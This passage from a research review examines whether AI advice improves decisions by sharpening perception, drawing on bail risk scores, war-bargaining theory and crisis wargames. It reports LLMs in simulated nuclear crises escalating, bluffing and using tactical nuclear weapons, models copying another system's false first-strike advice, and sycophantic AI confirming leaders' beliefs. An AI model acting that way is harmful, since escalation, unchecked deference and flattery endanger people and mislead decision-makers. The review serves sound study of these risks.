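One group estimated risk and another made the decisions, so nobody measured what the decision-makers themselves believed. Participants who estimated risk could earn a bonus for accuracy and may have studied the score more closely than the decision-makers did. If the decision-makers paid less attention to it, they still thought the loan applicants risky, and their refusals would look like new caution when they reflected old beliefs. The score also gave everyone the same number to start from, which may have moved individual beliefs about a defendant closer to the group average. That alone would make decisions follow the average more closely. Green and Chen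 say their data rule out some alternative explanations, such as greater confidence in the estimates, but testing these two directly would require the decision-makers' own estimates.

### Racial disparities

In the experiment, participants jailed Black defendants more often than white defendants, and the risk score widened the gap from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points. In the simulations, the changed use of risk lowered detention by 4.9 points for white defendants but only 3.0 points for Black defendants, which widened the gap by 1.9 points.

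Green and Chen expected this. Black Americans are more likely to face arrest, partly because of past and present discrimination, so their average risk in the data is higher. Anything that makes decisions depend more on measured risk will tend to widen the gap, even if people with the same risk get the same treatment.

In real courts, judges can also widen the racial gap by overruling scores unequally. Green and Chen cite several field studies in which scores increased racial disparities in detention, partly because judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on similar white ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a study of Virginia, where judges see a score at sentencing. In that study, departures from the recommendation tended to mean longer sentences for Black people.

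Later evidence is more mixed. The Dane County trial found no change in racial fairness, and a 2024 review of 21 articles found little evidence that scores affect racial groups differently, but also few good studies. These results do not refute Green and Chen's. The score in Dane County hardly changed decisions, so it could not have done much to widen or narrow a racial gap.

### What happened in working courts

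No field study seems to have measured estimates and decisions separately, as Green and Chen did. The nearest equivalent comes from Kentucky, where the advice to judges changed while the risk prediction stayed the same. Judges there already had a rating of low, moderate or high risk for each defendant. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone rated low or moderate.

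Albright compared defendants rated low or moderate risk with those rated high, before and after the policy change. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for the low and moderate groups. Some of the rise occurred because the new policy also required judges to consider the ratings, which she estimates they had previously used in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, she attributes a 30% to 40% rise in lenient decisions in borderline cases to the recommendation itself.

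The recommendation contained no new information about the defendant, so it probably changed judgement without changing perception. Albright argues that it worked by protecting judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the responsibility with whoever designed it. The results fit that account, but she did not measure judges' fear of blame. In the crisis-line experiment, too, instructions influenced people more than a description of the risk did.

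The effects of a score can also fade. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a large Texas county that introduced scores overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but the effect lasted no more than two months. Judges in Virginia also followed their tool less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have had modest effects at most, and that there is little sign that judges rely on them too much.

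### Whether the law asks for more weight on risk

Giving more weight to risk is not obviously a mistake. Angelova and colleagues write that the law lets bail judges consider facts about a defendant only if they bear on his risk of misconduct, so judges may not, for example, jail him for refusing to admit guilt. By that standard, a judge does her job better when her decisions follow risk more closely, and the participants who judged defendants in Green and Chen's experiment were right to give risk more weight.

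Green and Chen reply that a pretrial decision also has to protect the defendant's liberty, his ability to prepare a defence, and his family. A score measures only the risk of releasing him. If seeing the score leads judges to give that risk more weight, public policy has changed without any legislature debating it, and the judges may not realise this.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A rule about which facts a judge may consider does not settle how much risk justifies jail, and the concern for liberty applies to that second question. The defence is fairly strong for the defendants in the experiment, because participants kept nearly the same standard and applied it more consistently. It is weaker for the loans, because the standard became stricter in a programme meant to help people whom banks turn away. The defence also assumes that the score measures the right thing, but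 an arrest is not the same as a crime. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, the decisions of a judge who follows the score closely will reflect that difference.

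## Whether more accurate perception leads to better strategic decisions

Leaders make few strategic decisions of the same kind, such as whether to launch a first strike or buy a rival company, and they face opponents who react. A bail judge, by contrast, sees many similar cases, and the defendants are not trying to outguess her. People who expect AI to improve strategic decisions usually assume that it will give leaders a more accurate picture of the situation and that leaders will then choose better. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) quotes a senior American defence official who said in 2023 that AI can make commanders' decisions faster and more accurate.

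That account requires that advice make people more accurate and that greater accuracy improve what they do, and either step can fail. Most of the experiments in medicine, forecasting and the courts tested the first step, and far fewer tested the second.

### Splitting the effect of advice

In statistical terms, the claim is that perceptual accuracy is a mediator between AI advice and the decision. The usual model splits the effect of advice into two parts:

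total effect = direct effect + (effect of advice on accuracy × effect of accuracy on the decision)

The product in brackets is the indirect effect, which is how much advice changes the decision by changing the leader's perception. The direct effect is everything else that advice does to the decision, such as speeding it up or giving the leader something to blame.

In an invented example, a government faces many crises in which the other side is not about to attack. Without AI, its leaders launch a mistaken attack in 12% of them. AI advice raises the share of crises they assess correctly from 70% to 80%, and each extra point of accuracy lowers the rate of mistaken attacks by 0.4 points. But the advice arrives quickly, so the leaders debate less, which raises the rate of mistaken attacks by 3 points.

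| Effect of the advice | Change in mistaken attacks |
|---|---|
| Through accuracy (10 × −0.4) | −4 points |
| Direct, through haste | +3 points |
| Total | −1 point |

The rate of mistaken attacks falls only from 12% to 11%. It would fall to 8% if the leaders took as long over their decisions as before, but haste adds 3 points. If haste added 5 points, the better-informed leaders would make more mistaken attacks than they did without AI. A researcher who measured only accuracy would miss the effect of haste and call the advice a success. Counting only attacks would also miss it, and would probably not even reveal the drop, because a study would need about 16,000 decisions with advice and 16,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

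The figure of 0.4 is an average over many crises. In any one crisis, greater accuracy may not change the decision, as with the radar operator who became more certain that an aircraft was hostile but still held fire.

### What it takes to show cause and effect

If researchers randomly assign the advice, they can measure its total effect and its effect on accuracy. They still cannot be sure what accuracy does to the decision, because they did not assign accuracy at random. To read the model causally, they have to assume four more things:

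1. Nothing unmeasured makes leaders both more accurate and better at deciding. A patient leader may read reports carefully and also wait before firing, and her patience would then look like a benefit of accuracy.
2. The advice has no side effect that changes both accuracy and the decision. The invented example assumed that haste left accuracy alone, but leaders in a hurry may also check fewer facts.
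3. Accuracy affects decisions equally with and without advice. This probably fails in some settings, since Green and Chen's participants gave perceived risk more weight once they had seen a risk score.
4. Researchers measure beliefs well, and before the choice. People who answer afterwards may adjust their stated belief to fit what they did. Random errors in measuring beliefs also make perception look less important than it is.

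An experiment could replace some of these assumptions with random assignment. Participants would face a series of simulated crises in which the researchers know whether an attack is coming. One group would read an intelligence report, and another would get none. The researchers would separately randomise whether the report is accurate and whether it is labelled as coming from an AI system or from human analysts. Participants would state how likely an attack is and then choose what to do. Some would not be asked about likelihood, to test whether answering that question changes the choice.

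Comparing responses to identical reports under the two labels would show the effect of the stated source. Comparing accurate with inaccurate reports under the same label would show how much a report's accuracy changes beliefs and choices. Randomising the time limit as well would isolate the effect of haste. The researchers would still have to assume that a report's accuracy affects the choice only through the stated belief, so they should match the reports for length and tone.

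*Black Box Warfare* varied the source in this way, but measured willingness to approve strikes and not accuracy.

### Why accurate perception might prevent wars

Jervis (1988), a political scientist, argued that misperception often plays a large part in causing wars, especially when leaders misjudge another state's intentions. They may overestimate a state's hostility and attack it when it meant no harm, or underestimate its hostility and fail to deter its aggression.

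In earlier work he argued that decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already hold, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. He also argued that they tend to overestimate how coordinated and deliberate another government's actions are. If he is right, an AI system could help by pointing out evidence that does not fit the prevailing theory, but a sycophantic one would point out evidence that supports it.

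Another argument explains how states can go to war without psychological bias. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises the version that the political scientist James Fearon published in 1995. War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states fight anyway. One is that each has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. The other is that the two sides may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement.

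To see how private information can cause a war, suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100, war would cost each state 10, and A's true chance of winning is 60%. Each state will accept any share worth at least its expected gain from war.

| Situation | A's estimate that A would win | B's estimate that A would win | Least A will accept | Most B will give A | Deal possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
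| Both are right | 60% | 60% | 50 | 70 | Yes |
| Each overrates itself | 75% | 45% | 65 | 55 | No |
| Both make the same mistake | 80% | 80% | 70 | 90 | Yes |

A deal is possible as long as A's estimate exceeds B's by no more than 20 points, which is the combined cost of war as a share of the territory's value. In the second row, correcting A's estimate alone would make a deal possible, because A would then accept 50. AI might narrow such gaps by drawing on evidence that doesn't depend on the other side's word, such as satellite images.

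The third row shows why accuracy should not be treated as the goal. Both states are badly wrong about who would win, but they can still make a deal because they agree on the likely outcome.

### When accuracy does not help

Shared mistakes about intentions are more dangerous than shared mistakes about strength. Suppose both sides use AI systems that were trained on similar data and tend to misclassify routine exercises as preparations for an attack. Each government puts its forces on alert against a threat that does not exist, and each alert then gives the other side's system real evidence of danger.

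Accurate perception can also lead to an attack. A government that overrates a weak neighbour may leave it alone, and better intelligence would remove that protection. In Fearon's framework, weakness that both sides recognise should not by itself lead to war, but to a worse deal for the weaker state. The danger is greater when neither side can trust a deal to last.

Nuclear weapons are the most serious case. A country deters a nuclear attack partly through its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after being hit. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how AI might weaken this capability by combining data from drones and undersea sensors to track mobile missile launchers and submarines. A country that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has a reason to use them early, so its rival's more accurate perception would put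 both countries in more danger.

Horowitz doubts that this will happen soon, because launchers can move after they are detected and before a missile arrives, and tracking submarines would take a huge number of sensors and better batteries. But his example shows that "better decision" is ambiguous, since an attacker with accurate information may make a choice that is good by its own standards but terrible by everyone else's.

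The LessWrong post makes a related argument about AI itself. It focuses mainly on the second of Fearon's reasons, the inability to trust an agreement, and argues that this could lead to a pre-emptive war before one country develops superintelligent AI. If so, an accurate forecast of a rival's progress could make an attack more likely, because the country behind would know how little time it had left.

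Businesses do not usually face such dangers, but for them too, more accurate perception may not lead to better results. *The high cost of accurate knowledge* (Sutcliffe and Weber, 2003) compared top executive teams' survey answers about their markets with their companies' later financial performance. Companies whose executives were moderately accurate did better than those whose executives were highly accurate or highly inaccurate. Performance was also better where executives interpreted events positively and felt they had little control over them.

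Executives with the most accurate perceptions might plausibly do worse because precise information takes time and money to gather, and because a slightly optimistic view may encourage people to attempt difficult things. But the survey cannot show that accuracy did any harm, because executives in a troubled industry may have studied their market closely in response to its troubles.

Other research on managers is mixed. Sund's *Perceptual Accuracy, Knowledge Calibration and Performance in the Context of Environmental Issues* reviews one study of 20 organisations that linked accurate perception to better performance, and another that found a weak link in one of two industries and none in the other. Sund also asked 254 Swiss hotel managers how likely it was that the country's elderly population would grow by 2025, and counted 100% as the right answer. Managers who gave higher probabilities ran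 better-performing hotels, but managers whose confidence matched their accuracy did not run better-performing hotels.

If knowing about the ageing population had caused the better performance, it should have mattered most to hotels with many older guests. Sund found only limited evidence of that. The accurate managers may simply have been better managers, a hidden common cause that the first assumption rules out.

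Neither survey involved AI advice or random assignment. They measure how perception and performance go together, and say nothing about how perception became accurate.

### What happens when experts imagine an AI adviser

Chivvis and Kavanagh tried to think through the whole chain from perception to decision by having a group discuss an imaginary crisis in which China blockades Taiwan. They gathered experts on technology and the region for this 2024 project at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. When Chivvis and Kavanagh offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military options and predict the consequences, the experts immediately wanted to know how it worked. They also wanted to weigh its suggestions against those of the people in the room.

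Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI may slow decisions down, whereas in the invented example it speeds them up. The direct effect of AI advice could therefore be helpful, if the extra time lets leaders catch a mistake, or harmful, if the delay leaves them always reacting to the other side's last move.

The group also thought AI could either break up groupthink by raising options nobody had considered or make it worse. One expert compared having an AI system in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, since junior officials might not dare to contradict it.

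An adversary's AI may also make a country's perception less accurate, however good the country's own AI is. When the scenario included intelligence that China had handed some decisions to an AI system, the experts found it hard to tell whether the AI or a person had chosen China's moves. Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that leaders might then mistake a malfunction for a deliberate act. They cite an experiment by Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate when another country's AI-enabled weapon killed Americans by accident than when only a human operator was involved.

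The workshop is useful for finding effects that a simple model would miss, but it measured none of the links. The participants knew that the assistant was hypothetical and that no real ships were involved.

Horowitz's own article is also theoretical. He expects people to trust a new military technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as it deserves. An officer may accept a false warning in the first stage, and in the second may ignore a system that could have exposed one. He also argues that faster detection of missile launches could give leaders more time to think. That would be a direct benefit even if their beliefs ended up no more accurate. Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to settle whether AI will make nuclear crises more or less stable.

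### Wargames with experts and with LLMs

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 48 teams, made up of 214 national security experts, a fictional crisis near Taiwan. In the first part, each team advised the president on whether to let an American fleet use a new AI-enabled defence system. The researchers told each team, at random, that the system had assessed threats correctly either 70–85% or 95–99% of the time in testing.

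This made no detectable difference to the orders that teams recommended. That is surprising, because a system that is wrong in up to three cases in ten should worry people more than one that is wrong in at most one in twenty. But with about 24 teams in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences, of around 40 percentage points for an order that half the teams would choose.

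In the second part, the AI system had fired on Chinese vessels and caused many casualties. Some teams then read intelligence that China's leader thought the time was right to take Taiwan, and others read that China was calling for calm. This information about intentions did change their responses, as Jervis would expect, though Lamparth and colleagues did not record what the teams believed. They also designed the game to have no best choice, so it cannot show whether anyone decided well.

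The researchers then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate the same teams. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what the simulated teams chose. All three models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but a simulation that barely changes with the descriptions of the players is a poor substitute for an experiment on how leaders' beliefs affect their choices.

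Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, recorded beliefs before choices, as a test of mediation requires, but all of his players were LLMs. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose its own. Payne scored moves on a scale of escalation that reaches 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. In the games without a deadline, the results against other models were:

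| Model | Average forecasting error | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 1 | 3 |

GPT-5.2 forecast almost as accurately as Claude but lost every game. Its opponents had correctly learned that it would hold back, and escalated because they predicted no serious response. This is the clearest example in these studies of opponents' accurate perception leading to aggression, although it comes from only a few games.

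With a deadline, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive and won six of its eight games. Its opponents' expectations of its behaviour were suddenly out of date. In one game, the possibility that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal a real nuclear strike appeared in Gemini's written reasoning, but Gemini predicted only another threat. Payne concludes that spotting a danger does not guarantee an accurate forecast or a good response.

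Winning is also a questionable measure of good decisions in Payne's games, because Claude, the most accurate forecaster, used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, more often than either of the other two models. The games give some evidence about how forecasts relate to choices, but none about how AI advice would affect a human leader.

### Predictions about company takeovers

In *The Role of Predictions in Acquisition Decision Making*, Qu, Kumar and Tong (2026) trained a machine-learning model on 10,590 American acquisitions and used it to predict how buyers' share prices would react to 2,647 later ones. They measured the reaction from the day before the announcement to the day after.

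| Model's prediction | Deals | Share price reacted positively |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1,964 | 1,186 (60%) |
| Negative | 683 | 339 (50%) |

The model predicted the direction of the reaction correctly in 57.8% of cases. Qu and colleagues found this to be statistically significantly higher than both 50% (chance) and 51.8% (the share of earlier deals with a positive reaction). But 57.6% of the later deals had a positive reaction, so always predicting a positive one would have been right almost as often. The table shows that the predictions contained some information, but not much.

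Even weak predictions could be valuable if they identify the most expensive mistakes. The 2,647 deals raised the buyers' combined market value by $67.5 billion. Without the 683 deals that the model predicted would go badly, the gain would have been $80.9 billion, or 20% more. Half of those 683 deals were well received, but the losses on the others were larger than the gains. A few very large deals could account for much of the improvement.

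This calculation assumes that managers would have followed every prediction. No manager saw one, so the study does not test the first step, whether advice changes perception. The three-day change in share price also reflects only investors' early judgement of whether a takeover will work.

Qu and colleagues also found that deals took longer to complete when the market's reaction was further from the model's prediction, whether it was better or worse. They suggest that surprised managers stopped to gather more information. That would be an example of perception changing a decision, but the researchers used the model's predictions as a proxy for managers' expectations and didn't ask the managers themselves. Unusual deals might also both surprise investors and take longer to finish, although the researchers adjusted for several such differences, including deal size and regulatory review.

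### A test with nuclear early warning

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely showed American missiles approaching. Horowitz recounts that the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack.

*AI-nuclear integration*, Tao's undergraduate thesis, put 113 people in a similar position. Its experiment comes closest to measuring the whole chain, because each participant stated a belief and then made a decision. Participants read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. They had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch and to decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done.

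Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI system. One group's assessment was reliable in the first four crises, while the other's gave a plainly excessive warning in one of them. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest high risk, but the assessment put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a first strike.

| Group | Launched a first strike in the fifth crisis |
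|---|---|
| AI reliable until then | 31.4% |
| AI had already failed once | 9.1% |
| No AI | 8.8% |

The percentages are consistent with 11 launches among 35 people, 4 among 44 and 3 among 34. If those are the group sizes, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the reliable AI is about 5 to 41 percentage points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

The reliable AI also significantly raised people's own estimates of the danger, even though its assessment used only the 25 indicators they could read themselves. Across the crises, those estimates correctly predicted 89% of launch decisions. The tipping point was an estimated risk of about 61%.

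These results are consistent with advice changing decisions by changing perception, in this case for the worse. Anyone who adopted the AI's figure of 67% would have been above the usual tipping point. But the AI also told people to strike, and some may have followed this advice without becoming much more worried. Tao randomised the AI but not the beliefs, so another factor could also have influenced both beliefs and decisions. For example, hawkish participants may both see more danger and need less of it before firing.

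As Tao acknowledges, the experiment also had no group that received the same assessment from human analysts. Participants might have deferred to human analysts just as much. Most participants reported no relevant expertise, and an officer in a real crisis might be more careful or more exhausted than they were.

Seeing the AI fail once seems to have kept people from being misled by its false alarm, so practice with failures is a promising form of training. But the fifth crisis tested only how people responded to a warning that the evidence did not support. The same people might also have dismissed a correct warning about an attack that the indicators missed, which is the danger in Horowitz's second stage.

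Tao gave the same task to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. With the reliable AI's advice, GPT-3.5 launched in 90% of runs and GPT-4 in 40%. Neither model launched without the advice. One system's mistake could therefore spread to another that reads its output, and a commander might take their agreement for independent confirmation. Tao recommends that armed forces train such systems differently and keep them from seeing one another's conclusions.

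No study covered here both measures every link and separates the effect of perception from the other effects of advice. Green and Chen measured estimates and decisions in different people, and the Nvidia experiment measured only forecasts. Tao's design could go further with modest changes. One group could see only the 67% estimate and another only the recommendation. Both could come from either an AI or human analysts, and some of the warnings would have to be true.
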